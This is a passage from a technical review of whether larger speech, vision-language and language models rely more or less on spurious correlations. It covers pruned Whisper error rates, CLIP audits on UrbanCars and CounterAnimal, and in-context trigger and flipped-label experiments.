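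Only one of these recent studies compressed several sizes of the same model and measured performance on the worst group at each step. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from three sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which supplied the audio input to a language model. After each cut, they retrained the small component connecting the two models and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of transcription errors per hundred words. The table gives the rates for the largest Whisper, which has 32 layers.

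| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% |

Removing two layers improved the average error rate but raised the worst group's by 0.9 points. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of that rise could come from retraining the connecting component. The increases after removing more layers were far larger. With eight layers removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but both groups' error rates had nearly doubled, so the ratio between them was almost the same as before pruning.

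Removing just two layers from the two smaller Whisper models raised their average error, by 10.8 points for the 12-layer model and 2.3 points for the 24-layer one. A developer would have noticed this damage without checking any group. The comparison favours the large model, since two layers are a sixth of the smallest network but only a sixteenth of the largest. Even so, a large model's spare capacity can keep average error steady through a first round of compression, and the average is then a poor guide to whether the worst group's error has risen.

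## Audits of released vision-language models

All the classifiers so far learned their task from labelled examples. A vision-language model can classify images without any. CLIP, the best-known family of such models, has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers of equal length. Pretraining adjusts both encoders on pictures and captions from the web until each picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption. To classify a new picture $x$, a user writes a sentence $t_c$ for each label $c$, such as "a photo of a truck car", and the model chooses the label whose sentence fits best:

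$$f(x)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the encoders, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This procedure, called *zero-shot classification*, uses no task training set, so any spurious association in the predictions must come from the web data.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) traced an association between cartons and Chinese watermarks to the training data. Many of the carton photographs in ImageNet's training set have a watermark in Chinese characters, and so do many in LAION, an open collection of web images and captions. Adding a similar watermark to ImageNet's validation images raised accuracy on cartons by 16 percentage points for a CLIP model pretrained on 2 billion LAION pairs, and by 12 points for a smaller CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs. ImageNet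 has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the two gains differ by two images, which is too small a difference to show an effect of model size.

Matching pictures to captions does not by itself prevent these associations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, proved this for two linear encoders trained on pairs with one core and one spurious feature. The core feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$. The spurious feature has a mean of $\mu$ or $-\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, and agrees with the label with probability $p$. On examples where the two disagree, the error is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

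$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2_{\text{core}})^2\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}}$$

The theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1 and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+2)/2$. The numerator is then at most about zero, so the error is at least about one half. With $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}=1$, $\mu=2$ and almost no noise in the spurious feature, the error is at least 69%. The theorem also assumes that the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of training pairs. Released models are in a different setting because they learn from hundreds of millions of pairs or more, so the theorem does not predict how their errors change with size.

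### UrbanCars and the audit of 194 models

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. Each image shows a car pasted onto a street or a country road, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The label is the type of car, either urban (sedans and hatchbacks) or country (pickup trucks and vans). The two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

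In the training set, each attribute matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both attributes contradict the label in only 0.25% of images, or ten of the 4,000 for each label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on these images with ERM has an average accuracy of 98.5% when groups are weighted by their training proportions, but only 20.0% accuracy on the worst group. Zero-shot models are not trained on these images, so they can fail on a pickup truck in an alley only if they learned from web data to associate pickups with the country.

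Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 released models zero-shot on ImageNet, on CelebA's blond-hair task and on UrbanCars. The models cover 16 families and 24 pretraining datasets. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each property and each of the three scores. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
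|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Parameter count is one of the best predictors of ImageNet accuracy but has almost no relation to worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars. The number of image-text pairs used in pretraining loses much less of its predictive power between the two benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict WGA, with a correlation of 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars.

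Three of the most accurate models illustrate this:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, SO400M backbone | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| SigLIP 2, giant backbone | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2, bigG backbone | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

They are within 2 points of each other on ImageNet and within 4 on CelebA, but 55 points apart on UrbanCars.

### Comparing models that differ only in size

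These correlations mix the effects of size and pretraining data. To isolate size, Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair of models within each of 11 sets. Models in the same set shared a family, pretraining data, image resolution and patch size but had different image backbones.

| Benchmark | Mean change with a larger backbone | Comparisons with a gain | Comparisons with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
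| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA WGA | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars WGA | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

On CelebA, parameter count has a correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy (WGA) across all models, even though a larger backbone on its own slightly lowers WGA. This can happen when the larger models also learned from more data. Suppose two models with 100 and 200 million parameters learned from a small dataset and have WGAs of 42% and 41%, while two models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters learned from a large dataset and have WGAs of 86% and 85%. Within each pair, the larger model is a point worse, but across all four the rank correlation between size and WGA is 0.6.

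Something similar probably happened in the audit. The models pretrained on the three smallest datasets in the published comparison, with 13 to 128 million image-text pairs, had a mean CelebA worst-group accuracy between 41% and 44%. Every model in the matched sets was pretrained on at least a billion pairs and scored between 78.9% and 87.6%. The average loss of 0.56 points is also too small to count as harm, since the sampling error for one model on CelebA's 180 blond men is nearly 3 points at these scores.

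The UrbanCars average doesn't show the large swings in both directions. The table lists the WGAs in percent, from the smallest backbone to the largest, in the order B (base), L, H, g and bigG. "gopt" is SigLIP 2's giant backbone.

| Family and pretraining data | Pixels per side | Backbones | UrbanCars WGA | Change, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
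| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
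| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 256 | B, L, gopt | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 384 | B, L, gopt | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B | 512 | B, L | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |

Almost all of the average loss comes from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, which Google pretrained on its own dataset, WebLI. They account for 9 of the 26 comparisons and lose 14.9 points on average. The other 17 comparisons gain 1.5 points on average, but their pattern is also erratic. For example, the H backbone is the worst of its set with LAION-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B but the best with DataComp-1B.

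The 26 comparisons are also not independent. The four LAION-2B models supply six comparisons, so one unusual model affects three of them. Comparisons from different sets can also be related. The three SigLIP 2 sets differ only in resolution and have practically the same results on CelebA (86.7% for B and about 85.5% for L each time), so the audit counts one finding three times. The same problem affects the full group of 194 models, 85 of which belong to a single family. Significance tests that treat all 194 as independent therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

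The matched sets show that a model can score well without a large backbone. Only six of the 194 models ranked in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. One of the six was a SigLIP 2 model with a base backbone, which had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on CelebA and 83.2% on UrbanCars.

### The amount and the quality of the web data

Sarridis and colleagues consider training data the most reliable lever. Their main evidence on quality compares two datasets of roughly 2 billion pairs. Models pretrained on DFNDR-2B, which a trained filtering network selected, averaged 78.7% WGA on UrbanCars. Models pretrained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap of 25 points to curation, but their other dataset averages make this doubtful:

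| Pretraining data | How its makers selected it | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | filtering network, then "reinforcement" | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | filtering network | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | loose filtering | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | balancing by metadata | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | filtering by CLIP score | 81.1% | 62.0% |
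| CommonPool-1B | unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |

Models trained on DFN-2B score 16 points lower on UrbanCars than those trained on DFNDR-2B, although both datasets came from the same kind of filter. Most of the 25-point gap therefore lies between two curated datasets. The 16-point difference could come from the extra processing of DFNDR-2B or from the models trained on it, since the averages mix architectures. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, but its models do worse than those trained on the unfiltered data. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B come from the same pool of web pairs, and filtering made no difference on UrbanCars but was associated with a 28-point gain on CelebA.

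Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven sets of models, each sharing a family, resolution and patch size, and report that larger and curated datasets tended to give higher worst-group accuracy. So curation probably helps, but how much depends on the filter and the benchmark, and 25 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical gain.

The benefit of more data seems to level off. The average UrbanCars WGA of CommonPool models rose from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with 1 billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Models trained on 400 million LAION pairs averaged 60.3%, and those trained on 2 billion averaged 62.2%. Much of the 0.41 correlation between data size and WGA may therefore come from datasets that are very small by current standards.

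### How much depends on the prompts

A zero-shot classifier has no output layer trained for the task, so the wording of its prompts sets the threshold between labels. If one label's prompts happen to match photographs of cars in general better than the other's, the model will choose that label too often, and WGA will fall even if the model distinguishes the two kinds of car well. Menon and colleagues found similarly misplaced thresholds in trained networks.

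In the audit, the urban prompts named a compact, a sports car and a sedan, and the country prompts named a truck, a jeep and a pickup. The supplement to the conference version of the UrbanCars paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), lists the 68 car models in the country class. Only about a third are pickups or Jeeps, and most of the others are SUVs, vans and minivans. One is an Aston Martin convertible. A model that distinguishes car types well might match a minivan to the compact prompt rather than the pickup prompt. Larger models are likely to distinguish car types better, which could lower their scores. Sarridis and colleagues used car types to keep words about the surroundings out of the prompts, but they did not test other car types.

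Several results suggest that the wording and other details of the set-up matter a great deal:

- Sarridis and colleagues repeated the audit with 80 sentence templates instead of one. The correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which would be statistically significant if the 194 models were independent. For data size it rose from 0.41 to 0.49.
- Changing only the resolution from 256 to 384 pixels raised the giant SigLIP 2 model's UrbanCars WGA from 50.4% to 73.6%. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by half a point.
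- Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, measured a zero-shot WGA of 87.2% on UrbanCars for OpenAI's original CLIP with a ViT-L/14 backbone. This is higher than the best score in the whole audit, 86.4%, where the models pretrained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also measured a higher WGA for the ViT-L/14 than for CLIP's ResNet-50 version, which scored 64.8%. When they cut out each object with a segmentation model, put it on a grey background and classified the best cut-out, both models reached 100%. They used the correct label to choose the cut-out, which makes the task easier, but the larger model still reached 95.2% when they chose without the label. In their set-up, the surroundings caused the errors and affected the larger model less.

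Larger CLIP models also did consistently better on a threshold-free measure in *From What to How* (2025). The paper collected more than 220 cases in which CLIP responds strongly to the wrong images for a label, such as images that contain the label as written text, and added 50 known cases of spurious features. It then measured how often a model scores a true image of a class above one of these distractors. A model's general preference for one label does not affect this measure.

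Sampling error is a smaller problem. The supplement reports 500 test images, or about 62 per group, but the audit's scores mostly differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 per group. The standard deviation at a WGA of 60% is therefore between 3 and 6 points, which could explain differences like those in the first rows of the matched table, but not swings of 20 to 45 points.

Sarridis and colleagues explain the weak effect of size by the number of spurious attributes. The correlation between parameter count and performance was 0.52 on images where both attributes agree with the label, 0.49 where only the background conflicts, 0.25 where only the object conflicts, and 0.16 where both do. They conclude that larger models mainly become better at using context. However, the correlation is still slightly positive where both attributes conflict, so larger models do not appear to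 do worse on these images. The comparison between CelebA and UrbanCars is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the benchmarks differ in much more than the number of attributes. CelebA consists of real faces, while UrbanCars images show a car and an object a quarter of the image wide pasted onto a scene, which is presumably rare on the web.

### Real photographs of animals

The best-known test on real photographs is CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues built from pictures on the nature website iNaturalist. It covers 45 kinds of animal, each photographed against two kinds of background, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Wang and colleagues selected the backgrounds using the accuracy of a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 backbone, pretrained on LAION-400M. They kept animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, then put the photographs with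 the higher-accuracy background in an "easy" set (7,174 images) and those with the lower-accuracy background in a "hard" set (5,926). Models are tested on classifying the photographs among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

Wang and colleagues found that larger backbones had smaller gaps between the two sets. The same four LAION-2B backbones appear in the audit, so the results can be put side by side:

| Backbone | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Gap |
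|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 83.3% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H | 84.4% | 48.8% | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-g | 78.9% | 70.0% | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 87.6% | 78.4% | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The largest model is best on every measure. The fall at ViT-H occurs only on UrbanCars, which is another reason to suspect the details of that test.

Wang and colleagues found that more pretraining pairs did not reliably reduce the gap, but their datasets start at 400 million pairs, about where the gains in the audit level off, so the two results may not conflict. For the ViT-L backbone, going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the gap only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Filtered data helped much more, with a gap of 9.4 points for DataComp-1B and 10.2 for DFN-2B. Because the backbone is the same throughout, this is cleaner evidence for curation than the 25-point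 difference on UrbanCars.

It is less clear that the gap measures reliance on the background. Models trained only on ImageNet were not used to choose the photographs, but they also have a gap. It too shrinks with size, from 18.3 points for a ResNet-18 to 13.6 for a ResNet-101. This suggests that the hard photographs are hard partly for reasons other than the background. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out the animals and putting them on a grey background. For CLIP with a ViT-L/14 backbone, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained.

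In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They grouped an image's patches into regions, hid one region at a time from the model, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted label fell. They counted an error as caused by the background if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of a CLIP ViT-B/16's errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

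Some of the gain from size on CounterAnimal therefore probably comes from better recognition of animals. Large background changes can still lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, and the same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, and flaws in the edited images may explain part of it.

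The size of a gap is also hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, which each connect an image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their gaps were only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but the models recognized fewer than half of the easy photographs even when choosing from only 20 labels.

### Where larger networks look

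Self-supervised networks have no text encoder, so they cannot classify zero-shot. They are still relevant because, in all five families that Rammohan and colleagues tested, larger networks put less of their last-layer attention on the main object.

Larger networks find the object, but in a layer before the last. The largest DINOv2 network has 40 layers, and its attention was best placed at layer 32. From there to the last layer, the share of attention on register tokens rose from 41% to 55%. These are extra tokens that represent no part of the image, and some networks use them as working memory. The two smallest DINOv2 networks did not show this late shift. Rammohan and colleagues chose the best layer for each network on ImageNet and used its attention to crop images in five other datasets. This changed the layer in 60 cases, and performance improved in 40 of them.

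Using a small self-supervised network to crop images can also improve a vision-language model's WGA. OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP, had a zero-shot WGA of 46.9% on Waterbirds with a ViT-L/14 backbone. This WGA rose to 64.5% when the smallest DINOv2 network was used to choose where to crop each image.

This loss of focus probably does not explain the mixed effect of size in the audit, because models pretrained on captions do not show it. The smallest OpenCLIP model was the worst at finding the bird, with its point of strongest attention inside the box in only 17% of Waterbirds images, compared with 82% for the ViT-L/14. The rate was also 17% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was pretrained on different data, yet Rubinstein and colleagues measured its zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds at 83.6%, far above OpenCLIP's 46.9%. The two WGA measurements may have used different prompts, but attention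 maps are an unreliable guide to the WGA of these models.

Patch size has a more consistent effect. Rammohan and colleagues found that smaller patches improved the focus of self-supervised networks of the same size. In the audit, increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars WGA in six of seven matched comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. It made little difference on CelebA, where the face fills most of the picture.

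## Whether larger language models follow spurious cues in their prompts more or less

A language model can classify by in-context learning, from a few labelled examples in its prompt. Its weights do not change, so a larger model cannot do worse by memorizing rare examples, but it can still pick up a spurious correlation from the examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that models do this and concluded that larger models do it more. Their evidence that larger models do it more is much weaker than their evidence that models do it at all.

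### A cue planted in the examples

Tang and colleagues chose a trigger, a word or sentence unrelated to the label, and added it to the end of every example with one label. They then added it to test inputs with the other label. The invented prompt below uses the word "movie" as the trigger.

| Part of the prompt | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A warm and funny story from start to finish movie | positive |
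| Example 2 | The jokes fall flat | negative |
| Example 3 | The two leads are superb movie | positive |
| Example 4 | I wanted my money back | negative |
| New review | The plot makes no sense movie | to be filled in |

Two rules fit all four examples: the label gives the reviewer's opinion, or reviews ending in "movie" are labeled positive. For the new review, the first rule gives "negative" and the second gives "positive".

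The reviewer's opinion is the core feature and the trigger is the spurious attribute. The examples come from only two of the four groups, and the new review comes from one of the other two. This resembles the cat-and-dog task, where every training photograph of a cat was taken indoors. Only what the model learned in pretraining about reviews and the word "positive" favours labelling by opinion rather than by trigger.

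Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four sizes of Meta's OPT on two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), one of product reviews (CR) and one of social media posts labelled offensive or not (OLID). Each prompt had four examples, and the results are averages over the ten prompts that worked best on validation data. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the trigger conflicts with the correct label. The first number is for a one-word trigger and the second for the sentence "This is a shortcut."

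| Model | SST-2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 0.2 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 8.2 | 2.0 / 42.5 | not reported |
| GPT-2 large | 51.1 / 48.1 | 41.5 / 52.7 | 8.6 / 49.7 | not reported |
| OPT 1.3B | 5.8 / 21.8 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 7.8 / 49.8 | 5.4 / 29.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.8 / 27.4 | 13.7 / 17.4 | 3.8 / 58.6 | 3.5 / 20.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 8.5 / 23.6 | 12.5 / 20.1 | 5.4 / 49.2 | 11.2 / 25.1 |
| OPT 13B | 20.6 / 33.7 | 15.6 / 31.2 | 24.4 / 34.6 | 15.2 / 32.2 |

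Accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points when the triggers appeared only in the examples, and by less than 4 when they appeared only in the test inputs. The large drops therefore come from the link the prompt creates between trigger and label.

### How far the drops grow with size

The GPT-2 comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size. GPT-2 base scored 50.2% on SST-2 without any trigger, which is chance, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The sentence trigger still cut its accuracy on CR from 52.4% to 9.9%. GPT-2 large is smaller than every OPT model, but it had the biggest drops in the table on the film reviews.

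Within the OPT family, the drop does not change steadily with model size. On SST-2 with a word trigger, it was 5.75 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.82 at 2.7 billion, 8.51 at 6.7 billion and 20.63 at 13 billion. On MR, the smallest model dropped slightly more with the word trigger than the largest. On CR with the sentence trigger, the largest model dropped the least.

The pattern is clearer when averaged over the four datasets. The table also gives accuracy when the trigger conflicts with the label, which is the closest measure here to worst-group accuracy.

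| OPT model | No trigger | Drop, word | Remaining, word | Drop, sentence | Remaining, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 75.3% | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| 2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 77.3% | 30.9 | 51.9% |
| 6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 77.4% | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| 13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 71.1% | 32.9 | 57.1% |

The claim about size rests mostly on the 13B model's result with a word trigger, where its remaining accuracy was 4 to 6 points below that of the smaller models. With the sentence trigger, accuracy dropped about 30 points at every size, and the two larger models ended up slightly more accurate than the two smaller ones.

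Tang and colleagues also report that larger models lose more performance to spurious cues on a second kind of task, extracting information from a sentence. In one version, they put the sign "##" on both sides of the director's name in the examples and around an actor's name in the test sentence. However, their OPT results show the opposite trend. With a word as the trigger, the drop shrank from 15.6 points for the 1.3B model to 6.6 for the 13B model on directors' names, and from 7.5 to 2.9 on flight departure dates.

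### Learning whatever the prompt shows

Where larger models do lose more accuracy, they may just be better at learning from the prompt, including rules that the user did not intend, without necessarily having a stronger preference for easy cues.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested this by flipping the labels in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the models' answers against the correct labels. A model that ignores the examples and answers from its prior knowledge therefore keeps its usual accuracy, while a model that follows them falls far below 50%. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and the results are averages over six two-label tasks.

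The small models' accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer on more than three quarters of the inputs. Google's PaLM, with three sizes up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, with up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance.

In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so that the label names no longer hinted at the task. Accuracy fell sharply in small models but only slightly in large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion.

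Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment that included OPT, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They tested separately whether models could recognize a familiar task from the examples and whether they could learn a new rule linking inputs to labels. To measure the first ability, they gave the examples random labels, which show what the task looks like but not which label goes with which input. To measure the second, they used arbitrary symbols as labels. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with size. Given 16 examples, OPT 66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues suspect the OPT curves were noisy because the models had too little pretraining.

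"Reviews ending in 'movie' are positive" is also a new rule, so a model that is better at learning new rules from its prompt should learn it more readily. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), gives this explanation for reports that larger models follow cues more. It fits the OPT results fairly well, since the 13B model stood out only with the word trigger and much of the growth in this ability that Pan and colleagues measured came at larger sizes.

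Trends that hold for pretrained models may be weaker or absent after instruction tuning, the further training on tasks phrased as instructions that is now standard for chat models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. The tuned versions' accuracy never fell below chance, even when every label in the prompt was wrong.

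Newer open models of modest size also score near chance when the labels in their prompts are flipped. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on SST-2 when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. It followed the flipped rule about half the time, more often than if it had ignored the prompt but much less often than if it had learned the rule. Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of model size.

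### Why size might make a model notice more

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, derive a difference between small and large models in a simple case. The model is a single linear attention layer, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. It learns in context to predict a number from examples, and its size is the rank $r$ of its attention matrix, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along direction $i$, with the largest first, and each pretraining prompt has $N$ examples, the best model of rank $r$ multiplies direction $i$ by

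$$v_i=\frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i+\sum_j\lambda_j}\ \text{ for } i\le r,\qquad v_i=0\ \text{ for } i>r$$

On average, such a model recovers a fraction $\lambda_i v_i$ of the true effect of direction $i$. Suppose there are three directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and $N=20$. A model of rank 3 recovers 90%, 76% and 48% of their effects, respectively. A model of rank 1 recovers 90% of the first and ignores the other two. The rank-1 model therefore ignores both the information and the noise in the two minor directions, so noise in the prompt affects it less.

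By analogy, a small model might overlook a trigger that makes up a minor part of the input, while a large one takes it into account. The theorem is about random noise in the examples, not a cue that agrees with the label, so it supports the analogy only loosely.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two opposing tendencies grow stronger as models get larger. The researchers put a short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer that appeared in the text. For a question about Germany's capital, the text might be the false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich" or an unrelated word such as "Calculator". The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities.

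| Text before the question | Boost to the wrong answer, 111M parameters | Boost, 13B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Both rows come from Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models. A second family, Pythia, showed the same two trends. A boost of $\Delta$ multiplies a word's odds by $e^{\Delta}$ relative to any word whose score stays the same, so the random word's odds were multiplied by about 2.3 in the smallest model and 7.2 in the largest. Larger models also favour the correct answer more strongly before the boost, so a bigger boost does not mean that they give more wrong answers.

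Larger models thus became better at discounting text that contradicted what they had learned, but worse at ignoring meaningless text. The trigger in a review is closer to meaningless text, because pretraining gives a model no evidence against treating "movie" as a sign of a positive review. However, the experiment measures copying, not whether a model learns to link a word to a label.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

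Both readings predict that larger models will follow a trigger more when it agrees with the label in every example. Their predictions differ when the prompt contains counterexamples, such as a negative review that ends in "movie" and a positive one that does not. If larger models favour easy cues, they should still follow the trigger more than small models do. If they are better at learning from examples, they should also learn from the counterexamples and stop following the trigger sooner.

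| Examples in the prompt | If larger models favour easy cues | If larger models learn better from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger always agrees with the label | following rises with size | following rises with size |
| Same, with a few counterexamples | following still rises with size | following falls with size |
| Trigger placed at random | following rises with size, if the word attracts attention by itself | no following at any size |

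Testing a model family whose sizes were all pretrained on the same data would separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The score should also count only inputs that a model labels correctly without the trigger, which would avoid the problem with GPT-2 base. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses a measure of this kind on multiple-choice questions. It also tests the same questions with cues that name either the right answer or a wrong one, which shows whether a model can tell a useful cue from a useless one.

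Gupta and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B could barely tell correct hints from wrong ones. On questions they otherwise got wrong, both models followed a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" more than half the time, whether or not it was correct. The researchers then trained the models in four ways to give the same answer with and without a hint. This reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, and it worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options than before them. Because the models come from different families, the study does not show a trend with size.

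In Tang and colleagues' experiments with eight-example prompts, a trigger that appeared in only one example caused a larger drop in performance than a trigger that appeared in four. A model that weighed the evidence for each rule should follow the trigger less after seeing it once than after seeing it four times. The result suggests that good learning from the prompt is not the whole explanation, and that an odd word can have an effect just by standing out.

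### Cues that the model brings to the prompt

A model can also follow cues it learned before it saw the prompt. Song and colleagues call these "instinctive" shortcuts, as opposed to the "acquired" ones that come from the examples in the prompt. Instinctive shortcuts can come from pretraining or fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Tülu 3 all kept accidental correlations from their shared fine-tuning data.

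The largest test of such cues is Shortcut Suite, from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Models must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Half of the datasets come from HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but often does not follow from it. Yuan and colleagues gave each model the question alone or with three random examples from MultiNLI, and asked it either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The table averages accuracy over the three kinds of HANS pair in which the second sentence does not follow, so relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

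| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.3% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 59.2% | 49.3% |
| Three examples | 56.0% | 24.3% | 2.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Question only, step by step | 40.7% | 57.7% | 46.6% | 80.1% | 76.3% |
| Three examples, step by step | 38.2% | 40.3% | 52.9% | not reported | not reported |

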